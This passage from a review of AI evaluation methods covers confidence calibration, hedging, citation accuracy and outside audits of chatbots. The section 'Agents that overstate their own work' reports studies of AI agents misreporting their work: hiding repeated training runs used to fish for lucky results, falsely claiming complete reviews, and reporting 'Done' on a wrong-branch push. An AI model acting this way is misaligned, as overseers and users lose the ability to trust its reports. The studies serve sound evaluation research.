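Stated confidence was a poor predictor of correctness. The models used only a handful of values, most of them high, and in models without reasoning training these had no meaningful relation to correctness. Reasoning models did slightly better, especially the gpt-oss family on the harder datasets. A second method uses the probability a model assigns to "true" when asked whether its answer is true. For several models, this was nearly always close to 1. A third method multiplies the confidence values for the individual tokens (word fragments) in an answer. Long answers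 then score close to zero whatever their quality, since 300 tokens at 0.99 each multiply to about 0.05.

The fourth method, counting how many of the ten responses reached the same answer, tracked correctness well. So the models' responses contained information about their reliability that their stated confidence left out. But generating ten responses takes about ten times as much computation as generating one, and with free text someone has to decide which answers mean the same thing. The method also misses consistent mistakes, so if the shop's assistant wrongly recalls a thirty-day rule every time, it still scores 100% for agreement.

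These "long answers" each ended in one result that a program could check. But a help-desk reply may contain five separate claims, and a customer needs to know which are doubtful. The questions were also all in English.

### Asking about effort instead of confidence

Asking a model about something other than its confidence may produce a more useful number. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 38 tasks in eight domains, from coding to understanding people. After each answer, the model rated seven things from 1 to 10: effort, understanding, ability, pleasantness, esteem, relevance to its goals and, last, confidence. They treated a high effort rating as a prediction of failure.

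For most models, ratings of effort or ability distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than confidence ratings did. On standard tasks, the best rating beat confidence by an average of 10.1 AUROC points in proprietary models and 8.4 in open ones. On hard tasks, the gains were 6.7 and 8.9 points. These gains are probably somewhat inflated because they use whichever of the seven ratings worked best for each model. Effort predicted failure best on reasoning tasks, while confidence and ability were more often the best predictors on recall tasks. An assistant that mostly looks up policies might therefore gain little from replacing confidence with another rating.

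Pooling so many tasks also makes any rating look more useful than it would be within a single task. Suppose a model gives 90% confidence on every easy question and gets 90% right, and gives 50% on every hard question and gets 50% right. Within each group, its confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones, so AUROC is 0.5. If a tester pools equal numbers of both, AUROC rises to 0.74 because confidence is higher on the easy questions. Müller and colleagues plotted each dataset separately, which may partly explain why stated confidence looks worse in their results. Bhattacharyya and colleagues found that effort and ability ratings still largely predicted failure after they controlled for an outside rating of task difficulty, so pooling can't fully explain why those ratings looked useful. They also report that effort was better calibrated than confidence, but that result depends on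 how they converted ratings from 1 to 10 into probabilities.

In a further test on the hard tasks, models reflected on these qualities before deciding whether to answer. The table gives their selective accuracy.

| | GPT 5.2 mini | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | DeepSeek V3.2 | Gemini 3.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must answer | 38.5% | 28.2% | 38.2% | 52.4% |
| May abstain | 44.8% | 32.2% | 44.4% | 52.5% |
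| Reflects on confidence | 45.6% | 35.2% | 45.7% | 52.8% |
| Reflects on effort | 45.7% | 39.4% | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Reflects on confidence, effort and ability | 45.8% | 41.5% | 53.4% | 53.2% |

Reflection on all three helped Claude and DeepSeek a good deal but hardly helped GPT and Gemini. Gemini's advance ratings partly predicted which questions it would get wrong, but it seldom abstained on those questions. Selective accuracy can rise simply because a model answers fewer questions. DeepSeek's abstentions scored 0.55 on a measure that combines precision and recall when it reflected on effort alone, and 0.48 when it reflected on all three. Its jump to 53.4% may therefore have come with more needless abstentions.

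### Do the numbers carry over?

Calibration depends on the population of questions, and changes in difficulty are among those that disturb it most. In a preregistered study of 11 models, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the models were overconfident on average, more so on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones. A benchmark harder than the shop's real questions will therefore tend to make an assistant look more overconfident than it is in use.

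In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), confidence was lowest when a model's reasoning failed, but stayed high from start to finish when the model hallucinated. A help desk using a confidence cutoff would then be more likely to catch a miscalculated refund than an invented returns policy.

Evidence on whether calibration varies by language is mixed. *Beyond Calibration* found that translating tasks into an underrepresented language made little difference to calibration, with only minor changes in GPT-5.4. *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026) cites older studies that found worse calibration in languages with little training data (Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) and in most languages other than English (Yang and colleagues, 2024). Models have improved since then, which may explain the difference. *Shared Doubt* (2026) tested probes, which are small classifiers that read confidence from a model's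 internal activity, and found that their calibration carried over best between languages in which the model was about equally accurate. If stated confidence behaves the same way, a shop opening in a second country could start by comparing accuracy in the two languages. A translated test would still miss the new customers' questions about different couriers and consumer laws.

A model's stated confidence can also depend on how a tester asks for it. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) varied whether the prompt asked for a "probability", a "confidence" or a "certainty", and on what scale. These changes affected the stated confidence, though less so in larger models. An assistant that gives customers a confidence rating out of 10 therefore needs to be tested with that same rating.

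Training can partly correct a model's stated confidence. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) added a calibration stage to the training of a small Gemma model and tested it on six benchmarks, three of them unlike the training data. Average ECE, which measures the gap between confidence and accuracy, fell from 23.4 to 12.5 points, while AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, rose only from 70.5 to 74.0. Both scores also improved in experiments with four formats for stating confidence, including whole numbers and the labels low, medium and high.

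### Whether a hedge means anything

Most replies express confidence in words rather than percentages, and "probably" has no fixed probability to compare with accuracy. Yona and colleagues (2024) proposed a different standard, which calls a reply faithful if its wording is as decisive as the model's consistency warrants. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) extended this standard to more models and tasks. To measure consistency, the tester asks the same question 20 more times and checks how far the new replies support each claim in the original. A judge model scores how decisive the original wording is, from 0 to 1. Faithfulness is 1 minus the average gap between decisiveness and consistency.

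Suppose the shop's assistant writes, "You can return the headphones, probably within 14 days." All 20 new replies say that a return is possible, but only 10 give 14 days and the others contradict it. If the judge scores the first claim 1.0 for decisiveness and the second 0.6, faithfulness is 1 − (0 + 0.1)/2 = 0.95. Without "probably", the second claim would score 1.0, and faithfulness would drop to 0.75.

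Liu and colleagues tested 16 models on 10 datasets and found that, by default, the confidence the models expressed was largely unfaithful to their internal confidence. A general instruction to express uncertainty helped only slightly, and some methods that align confidence with accuracy made faithfulness worse. Prompts that told models to reflect on their own confidence improved faithfulness by up to 61%, and human judges preferred the resulting replies to those from a simpler prompt 83% of the time.

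The judge is a weak point. Its decisiveness scores had a correlation of 0.67 with human ratings on short answers, compared with 0.21 for the original 2024 set-up. That is still weak enough that a small difference in faithfulness between two systems may mean little to readers. Faithfulness, like agreement between responses, also can't reveal a mistake that a system makes consistently.

A model might use "perhaps" differently from people but consistently enough that a company could learn what the word means in that model's answers. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this with 13 models and 11 datasets. For each hedge, they averaged how consistently the model repeated claims containing it, then used that average to predict consistency on other questions. GPT-5's average error was 0.11 within a dataset and 0.26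 across datasets. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose only from 0.08 to 0.12, but its consistency was easier to predict because its confidence was nearly the same whichever hedge it used.

The order of the hedges seemed more stable, with a rank correlation between datasets of 0.88 for Qwen3-32B and 0.86 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but these figures fell to 0.27 and 0.39 when Liu and Cohan left out sentences without any hedge. For models like these, the presence of a hedge is more informative than its wording, and a shop can learn little from whether a model writes "possibly" or "probably". The prompts also told models to hedge when uncertain, so hedges may be scarcer in ordinary use. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites Ulmer and colleagues (2025) for the finding that models favour decisiveness and hedge little.

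### Agents that overstate their own work

An agent's report on a task it has carried out also indicates how far the user can rely on the result. A tester can compare the report with a log of what the agent did. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes such a check by the research group Epoch AI. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each got 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips to invent a training method as good as a recent human-designed one. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human-designed method's gain, and Fable 5's failed to improve performance.

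Both write-ups made the results look better than that. The agents had repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to score well by luck. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing and only for some measures. Sol's write-up omitted them. Both write-ups also described the new mechanisms at length, though they had little effect, and barely acknowledged the existing work behind them. Much of the misleading effect came from omission, which a grader looking only for false sentences would miss. One task and two agents are too few to establish how common this is.

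*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), by the Tara Research Team, gives rates for a simpler task. Agents built on 12 models had to review sets of files, and in 67.9% of runs they left at least one file unread. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, or about 55% of all runs, the final report either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the unread files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had read everything. The rates come from five scenarios and are weak evidence of how often a refund agent would do the same, but they show that the problem extends well beyond research.

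An agent's report can also be wrong when its tests pass. In a case from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), an agent passed 225 tests, pushed its changes and reported "Done", but it had pushed them to a different branch from the one the request was tracking. In that study, 69.3% of the unfaithful claims overstated the task's success. If the shop lets its assistant issue refunds, a tester should check "I've refunded you" against the payment record, however confident the sentence sounds.

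### What readers infer from the text

Even a model with good internal confidence may fail to convey it to readers. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* with 301 people in the United States. Each participant saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, calculated from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. Participants never saw this internal confidence.

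In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' ordinary explanations. The table gives AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones.

| | Model's internal confidence | Readers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini, short answers | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Readers were only slightly better than chance at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. They also tended to overestimate accuracy, though this was probably due in part to the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues selected questions to cover the whole range of model confidence, and the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. A reader who expected a chatbot's usual accuracy would therefore have overestimated accuracy on these questions. The low AUROC is harder to explain this way, because it depends only on how readers ranked the answers.

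In the second experiment, another 179 people saw explanations that varied in wording and length. They were least confident in answers explained with "I am not sure", more confident with "I am somewhat sure", and most confident with "I am sure". Longer explanations also raised their confidence but didn't help them spot errors. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when they saw only the answer and a statement of certainty. A shop that asks its AI system for longer replies could therefore increase customers' trust without making them better at telling which answers are right.

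Steyvers and colleagues then estimated the effect of matching the wording to the model's confidence, by keeping only the judgements where a participant happened to have seen a suitably worded explanation. In these judgements, readers' estimates were better calibrated and separated right answers from wrong ones better than in the first experiment. This was a simulation from existing data, so nobody used an assistant whose hedges were consistently informative. People might learn to rely on such hedges over time, or stop noticing them.

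### From better judgements to better decisions

In the multiple-choice part, participants also chose their own answers after seeing the model's. With GPT-3.5 they got 51% right against the model's 52%, and with PaLM 2 they got 45% against 47%. They agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. Matching the wording to the model's confidence improved their judgement of the model but not their decisions. Most participants lacked the specialist knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a better one.

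Other research is more encouraging. Liu and colleagues cite older studies in which expressing uncertainty made users more cautious and more accurate. They also cite Kim and colleagues (2024), among others, on the danger that people rely too much on overconfident text. These findings can be consistent with the result from Steyvers and colleagues if a warning helps mainly when people can act on it. For example, a customer who doubts an answer about returns can open the policy page or phone the shop.

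A reader experiment should therefore include those options. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) assigned participants to see uncertainty marked on individual words, on parts of the reasoning, on the whole answer or not at all. They answered eight questions and could follow the model's links or search Google before making each decision. All participants saw the same prepared replies, which makes the groups comparable, but they couldn't ask follow-up questions as real customers do.

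A team can first run a smaller study to help design the warnings. In *U-Lens* (2026), 12 people with an average age of 23 highlighted passages that seemed uncertain in long answers. They explained their choices and said what they might do next. A study this small can't show how often customers miss a hedge, but it may show that readers don't recognize a particular phrase as one.

When people make the final decision, the evaluation should test how good their decisions are when they use the system. Suppose a shop's AI assistant gives 100 answers, 20 of them wrong, and hedges on 20 answers, 12 of them wrong. If every customer who sees a hedge phones the shop and gets the correct answer, customers act on 8 wrong answers instead of 20, and the shop takes 8 needless calls. If only a quarter of them phone, customers still act on 17 wrong answers. The hedges are equally accurate in both cases, so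 testing the model alone would not reveal the difference. The shop could instead randomly assign customers to replies with or without hedges, and measure wrong decisions, needless calls and time spent checking.

### When software acts on the number

Sometimes no person reads the model's confidence. A company can have a small, cheap model answer first and pass the question to a larger one when confidence is low. *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* examines this arrangement across tasks and languages. To test this step, the company needs the error rate and cost at a given confidence cutoff, and an experiment with readers would add nothing.

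The software also doesn't need a number that sounds right to people. In the first table of this section, the assistant that gives 90% or 50% works well with a cutoff of 80%, where the software accepts four correct answers and rejects the other four. The assistant that gives 60% or 20% produces the same split with a cutoff of 40%, despite its ECE of 0.35. With the assistant that always gives 75%, any cutoff accepts all eight answers or none. An effort rating could also work if the company sets the cutoff using its own graded questions.

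As with returns from abroad, a single cutoff may be too lenient for some groups of customers. A company that serves customers in several languages would have to grade answers in each language to find out whether it needs separate cutoffs.

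## Citation tests: whether sources exist, support the claim and were used

If an assistant tells a customer they have "probably 14 days" to return an item and links to the returns page, the customer can check the answer there. The link helps only if the page exists and supports the answer. A tester also needs to know whether the assistant left other claims without a source, and whether it took the answer from the page or answered from memory and added the link afterwards. These four questions need separate tests because a system can do well on one and badly on another.

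Suppose the shop's assistant replies in five sentences with four citations.

| Sentence | Cited page | What the page contains |
|---|---|---|
| 1. You can return opened headphones within 14 days. | Returns | the same rule |
| 2. You need the receipt and the original box. | Returns; Packaging | Returns: only the receipt; Packaging: only the box |
| 3. Return postage is free. | none | |
| 4. Your refund will arrive within five working days. | Refunds | ten working days |
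| 5. Would you like me to start the return? | none | |

All the cited pages exist. Citation support is the share of citations whose source backs the attached claim. The returns page backs sentence 1. The two pages cited for sentence 2 fully back it only when combined, so both citations count. The refunds page contradicts sentence 4. Support is therefore 3 out of 4 citations, or 75%.

Citation completeness is the share of claims needing a source that the cited sources fully back. Sentence 5 makes no claim, and the cited pages fully back sentences 1 and 2 of the remaining four, so completeness is 50%. If the assistant dropped the citation from sentence 4, support would rise to 100%, but the customer would still get the wrong refund date.

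The scores also depend on scoring rules that readers rarely see. If each cited page must support the whole sentence on its own, both citations in sentence 2 fail and support drops to 25%. Some testers assume that a citation also covers the uncited sentences just before it. Under that rule, sentence 3 has a source if the refunds page mentions free postage, and completeness rises to 75%. None of these scores measures whether the assistant used the pages to write its answer.

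### From human judges to an automatic benchmark

In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) defined "citation precision" as the share of citations that support their sentence and "citation recall" as the share of sentences that their citations fully support. They had people judge replies from Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat to 1,450 queries. Precision averaged 74.5%, but recall averaged only 51.5%.

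The replies that people found most helpful tended to have the least accurate citations. Liu and colleagues suggest that some systems copied text closely from web pages, so their statements were easy to support but not always relevant. A shop that chose an assistant by citation support alone might get one that pastes in policy text without answering the question. NeevaAI also declined to answer 22.7% of the queries, while the others declined fewer than 0.5%. As with selective accuracy, testers should report coverage alongside citation scores.

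Human judging is slow, so Gao, Yen and colleagues automated it in ALCE, a benchmark introduced in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (2023). A model trained to recognise whether one text implies another replaces the human judges. Systems answer 3,000 questions using a fixed collection of 100-word passages.

On one of ALCE's three datasets, ChatGPT's citations scored 73.6% for completeness and 72.5% for support when it read five passages before answering. When it answered from memory and a search tool then attached the best-matching passage to each sentence, both citation scores fell to 26.7%, while the score for correct answers fell only from 40.4% to 38.3%.

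ALCE also scores correctness, because a system could get nearly perfect citation scores by copying a passage and citing it. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), a survey, found nine studies that reused the benchmark. *CiteEval* (2025) adds distinctions that a yes-or-no judgement misses, such as whether a citation is redundant or whether a better source was available.

### References and links that do not exist

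A model that writes from memory can invent references. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o for six short literature reviews on mental disorders, each with at least 20 references. They searched academic databases for every reference. Of 176 references, 35 (19.9%) were fabricated, and the rate varied sharply with the topic.

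| Topic | Fabricated references | Real references without errors |
|---|---|---|
| Major depressive disorder | 4 of 68 (6%) | 41 of 64 (64%) |
| Binge eating disorder | 17 of 60 (28%) | 26 of 43 (60%) |
| Body dysmorphic disorder | 14 of 48 (29%) | 10 of 34 (29%) |

Researchers have published far more on depression than on the other two disorders. The pattern fits the theorem by Kalai and colleagues, which predicts more errors on facts that appear rarely in training data. The effect of narrowing the request to digital treatments is less clear. The fabrication rate rose from 17% to 46% for binge eating disorder but fell from 32% to 24% for body dysmorphic disorder. GPT-4o wrote only one review for each combination of disorder and request, so another run could give quite different figures.

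GPT-4o supplied a DOI, a permanent identifier for a publication, with 33 of the fabricated references. Of those DOIs, 21 led to a real article on an unrelated subject, so checking only whether links open would have missed these fabrications.

The 19.9% rate shouldn't be applied to an assistant that searches, because Linardon and colleagues tested a model without retrieval. Their prompt also gave the model little opportunity to answer that it couldn't name 20 relevant papers. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) makes the broader criticism that existing studies ask for references outright, so they don't establish whether models produce citations without being asked.

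Search reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, checked links from ten models and agents. They classified a dead link as stale if the Wayback Machine, a web archive, had a copy of the page, and as invented if it didn't. Depending on the system, 5% to 18% of all links were dead, and 3% to 13% of all links were apparently invented. The archive is incomplete, so some of the "invented" pages may have existed.

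Deep research agents run many searches and write long reports. The two in this study invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for the eight simpler search systems. But that average combines 13.3% for Google's agent with 3.5% for OpenAI's, so it is a poor guide to any particular agent. In a separate test, the share of Claude Sonnet 4.5's links that were dead varied by subject, from 4.0% in mathematics to 17.4% in healthcare.

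Dead links are probably the easiest citation failure to fix. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool for checking links, confirmed dead links fell below 1%, although the tool couldn't classify another 10% to 20%. A shop can run such a check on every reply before the customer sees it.

### Real pages that do not support the claim

Wu and colleagues at Stanford built SourceCheckup to test whether the sources a model cites support its medical answers. The pipeline, described in Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024), generates questions based on Mayo Clinic pages for patients, a reference work for doctors and a Reddit forum. It collects a model's answers and sources, splits each answer into statements and uses GPT-4 to check each statement against the sources. Doctors reviewed hundreds of statements, and GPT-4's judgments matched their consensus more often than the doctors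 agreed with one another.

GPT-4 with web search performed best of the five models tested, but up to 30% of its statements were not supported by any source it provided, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one such statement. Results were worst for questions based on Reddit, where the sources fully supported only 30% of its answers. One answer recommended a starting dose of 360 joules for one type of defibrillator, but the cited source discussed only another type. Someone checking only whether the source was on the right topic could easily have missed this error.

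Those models are old, but newer systems still have the problem. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) sent 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026 and examined its AI Overviews, the generated answers above the search results. After correcting for their classifier's errors, they estimate that the cited pages supported 56.7% of the cited statements. Factual claims without a citation made up 20.8% of all statements. In one overview, the advice to keep a child awake after a bump on the head did not appear on any of the cited pages.

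Overviews had no citations more often for high-risk questions (17.6%) than for low-risk ones (6.4%). The questions came from a benchmark of health conversations and averaged 44 words. Overviews without citations tended to follow longer questions, so they may be rarer in ordinary searches.

Research agents have a similar gap between finding a relevant page and reporting it correctly. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 130 research queries. The table shows results for four of the models.

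| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

A reader who clicks a link from GPT-5.4 will nearly always find a relevant page, but about half the time the page won't support the claim. As the agents' limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload. The agents may also have made more detailed claims as they searched more, which would be harder to support, and the experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

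*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) collected answers from the websites of public search and research products and found citation accuracy between 40% and 80%. It also found that products that list many links often leave them uncited in the text. A long list of sources can make an answer look well researched even if no sentence relies on them.

A system can score low on completeness without making things up. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) traced errors through three open-source research systems in which several agents pass notes to one another. In Nvidia's AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in final reports came from the orchestrator, the agent that assembles the report. About 31% of the orchestrator's errors were inventions. The rest were citation mistakes, such as omitting the source of a statement that its notes supported.

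Agents that condensed one document at a time made mistakes in fewer than 15% of sentences, while an AI-Q agent that summarised all the results of a search made them in 62%. These figures are approximate, because the automatic method matched human labels on only 76% of 50 sentences. Still, a developer who sees a low completeness score should find out which kind of error caused it, because carrying citations forward more carefully won't stop an agent from inventing facts.

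### Testing whether the answer depended on the source

Suppose the assistant learned the 14-day rule in training and cites the returns page only because the same number appears there. The citation is correct, and customers get the right answer for now. But if the shop changes the period to 21 days, the assistant may keep answering "14 days" and cite a page that now contradicts that answer.

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation faithful only if the source supports the statement and also helped cause the model to make it. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) points out that a model can produce identical text whether it used the document or its memory. A tester therefore has to change the documents or examine the model's internal activity to tell which one it used.

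Wallat and colleagues took short phrases that the model Command R+ had supported with a citation, such as "Emperor penguin", added them to other documents and asked the same question again. A bare phrase is not evidence for an answer, so citing the altered document suggests that the model was matching words. Command R+ cited the altered document in 12% of cases when it was a random document, 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when the model had previously cited it for something else.

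These percentages show how often a planted phrase misled the model, so they don't mean that 57% of its ordinary citations are unfaithful. The experiment also covers only one model, and the added text might have changed how the model reached its answer.

Another approach is to remove a document and see whether the answer changes. *ProvenAI* (2026) describes a model that correctly answered whether two film-makers had the same nationality and cited exactly the documents that the dataset lists as evidence. Removing one of those documents had little effect, but removing any of seven uncited documents changed the answer or the set of citations. This is a single example, but it shows that citations can fully support an answer and include all the listed evidence, yet poorly reflect which documents influenced it.

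In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) remove a piece of information and check whether the model's answer changes. They count the information as influential if the model gives the answer it points to when the information is present, but at most once in four attempts without it. They count it as not influential if the model still gives that answer in at least three of four attempts without it. They then check whether the model credits the information in its final answer.

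One test gave eleven frontier models answers suggested by a user. Nine of the models credited the suggestion in only 1% to 31% of the cases where it had changed their answer. GPT-5 mini credited it in 71% of those cases, but also in 65% of the cases where it had made no difference. It was therefore right in 71% of the first kind of case and 35% of the second, an average of 53%, barely above the 50% expected from chance. The highest average among the eleven models was 66%. Models may treat a retrieved page differently from a user's suggestion, so these rates don't apply directly to the shop's policy pages.

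The ability seems trainable. Zhou and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3-8B on examples labelled by this removal test, and its score rose from 49% to 86%. But training only on user suggestions made the model worse at crediting other kinds of information, such as retrieved passages.

Removing a document may not reveal that the assistant used it if another document contains the same information. If two policy pages both give 14 days, deleting either one doesn't change the answer, even if the assistant read both. The shop can avoid this problem by changing the period to 21 days on every page in a test copy and checking whether the answer changes too. Outside testers can't edit the web pages that a public search product reads. They can't rely on the displayed citations either, since *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) warns that these are not a complete record of what a system retrieved.

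### Why citation scores change between settings

Citation results depend most on whether the system searches the web. In the SourceCheckup study, four of the five models produced many invalid links, while the one with web search did not. A deployed assistant may search for some questions and answer others from memory, so its overall citation score partly reflects how often customers' questions trigger a search. Testers who record whether the assistant searched can report the two cases separately.

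The type of document also affects how easily a citation can be checked. ALCE's passages come from a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia, so they never change, and each is short enough to check quickly. Search products cite whole live pages, where the relevant sentence may be hard to find or may have disappeared since the answer was written. In the link study, 6.6% of the links from OpenAI's research agent led to pages that had once existed but were no longer available. A tester can avoid part of this problem by saving each cited page when the system produces its answer.

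High scores on ALCE or in web research don't show that a shop's assistant can cite the right clause in a long returns policy, because the shop's policy folder resembles neither ALCE's 100-word passages nor the whole web. Onweller and colleagues, whose scores come from web research, acknowledge that they didn't test systems citing a company's internal documents.

Testers also differ in how they treat unreadable pages. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues exclude them, which made up about 15% of the links in their audit, while Onweller and colleagues mark a link as failed if a paywall blocks it. Suppose 15 of 100 citations lead to unreadable pages, and 51 of the other 85 support their claims. Excluding the unreadable pages gives a support rate of 60%, while counting them as failures gives 51%. If all 15 unreadable pages support their claims, the true support rate is 66%.

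Excluding statements can also bias the result. In the audit of AI Overviews, Agnoli and colleagues counted a statement with one readable and one unreadable page as supported if the readable page backed it, and otherwise left it out. Statements with an unreadable page could therefore raise the support rate but never lower it.

A judge can fail a good citation because it didn't receive enough of the page. The judge that Onweller and colleagues used for relevance was given only 5,000 characters of each source. If a long terms-and-conditions page covers headphones near the end, a judge with that limit could mark the page as irrelevant, even though a customer who scrolled down would accept the citation.

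### Well-cited answers from poor or old sources

All these tests arguably miss what readers care about most, which is whether the answer is true, and the evidence on AI Overviews supports this objection. Overviews whose citations backed more of their statements were no more accurate when judged against criteria written by doctors. For questions where the doctors had listed a specific inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid, 22.2% of the overviews contained it. Errors in the automatic grading may have hidden a weak relationship between citation support and accuracy, but citation support is still a poor substitute for checking the answer.

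The quality of the sources is one possible reason. Agnoli and colleagues found that the cited pages scored lower than the top five ordinary search results on four of six credibility criteria, such as whether a page identifies its authors. But *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) examined 7,583 overviews and found the cited websites more credible than others on the first page of results. The two audits used different questions and measures of quality, so a finding about health pages may not hold for news or shopping.

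A cited page may also have been written by another model. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) checked pages cited by four search assistants and found that a detection tool flagged about 16% of the unique sources as AI-generated. Such a page can be accurate, and the detector can be wrong. But if nobody checked the text before publishing it, a reader who follows the link may find only the same made-up claim repeated.

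*When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, distinguishes between whether a source supports a claim and whether it suits the user's situation. A reliable page about adult doses can fully support a statement about how much medicine to take, but still be dangerous when a parent is asking about a child.

The shop would face the same problem if its returns page were two years old. An assistant that read the page, repeated its rule and linked to it would pass all four citation tests but give the customer the wrong deadline. To catch this error, the tester needs the answer staff would give today. The shop also needs someone to keep the page up to date.

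## Outside tests and error reports on products in use

Fact-checkers, journalists, doctors and lawyers also test chatbots that the public already uses, by asking them questions and grading the answers by hand. These chatbots include the search tools, instructions and filters that companies have added to their models, so the testers don't have to guess at them. But the testers choose the questions, so the results can differ from those in samples of real conversations.

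### The same question on different days

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok the same questions every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026. Its *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October, covers 22 questions whose answers staff graded by hand. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as asylum support.

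The graders used five criteria: factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Timeliness includes whether a chatbot recognises that its knowledge may be out of date. Transparency covers whether it expresses uncertainty, cites good sources, acknowledges limitations and separates fact from opinion. A chatbot that cites well but never expresses uncertainty could therefore get the same transparency score as one that expresses uncertainty well but cites nothing. A buyer who cares about only one of these behaviours would need the separate annotations.

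The chatbots answered many of the questions reliably, and none repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive ones. But some errors were intermittent, and TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report on the benchmark, describes several. When asked when England last won a major football trophy, some chatbots correctly answered 2025, when the women's team won the European Championship, but on other days they answered 2022. DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as prime minister on 15 September, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. Gemini and Claude sometimes gave £8.86 as the current weekly payment for asylum seekers, but the rate had risen to £9.95 in June 2025.

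Gemini made a subtler error on 4 August, when it said that 12,210 people had crossed to the UK in small boats in the first half of the year. It had subtracted the 2,316 arrivals in July from the 14,526 arrivals up to 1 August. The arithmetic was right, but the result included the arrivals on 1 August. A link to a page with both numbers would have looked like good support for the answer, though the first-half total can't be calculated from those numbers alone.

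Several chatbots also gave the rule for one part of the UK as if it applied everywhere, although many rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. A good reply would ask where the user lives or give the rule for each nation. TRT Haber reported that Chris Morris, Full Fact's chief executive, said the answers came in the same confident tone whether they were correct, out of date or about something that hadn't happened yet. If so, readers couldn't use the tone to decide which answers to check.

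Asking five chatbots the same 22 questions every day for about 70 days yields up to 7,700 answers. This repetition makes the benchmark good at catching intermittent errors, since a test on a single day has only a one-in-ten chance of catching an error that appears on 7 days out of 70. But the benchmark still covers only the subjects of those 22 questions.

Asking once a day also can't show why an answer changed. The company may have updated the model, the search tool may have found different pages, or the model may have given a different answer by chance. Chance can have a large effect. HealthDay's *AI Gets a 'D' When Judging Scientific, Medical Claims* (2026) describes a study in which researchers asked ChatGPT to judge more than 700 scientific claims ten times each, with identical prompts. For several claims, it answered "true" five times and "false" five times. Asking every question several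 times on the same day would show how much answers vary by chance alone.

### What the 45% in the news study measures

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC ran a much larger study of answers about the news. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity between 24 May and 10 June 2025. The questions came from searches by audiences, and most of the broadcasters translated them into their own language. 271 journalists graded 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them.

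They rated a problem as significant if it could materially affect the quality of the answer, for example by misleading the reader about the facts. The table gives the share of answers with at least one significant problem of any kind, and the share with a significant sourcing problem.

| | Any significant problem | Significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
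| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |
| All four | 45% | 31% |

Gemini looks by far the worst, almost entirely because of its sourcing. The assistants were similar on accuracy, with significant problems in between 18% and 22% of each one's answers. The sourcing rating covers more than whether the cited sources support the answer, because it also counts answers with no sources at all.

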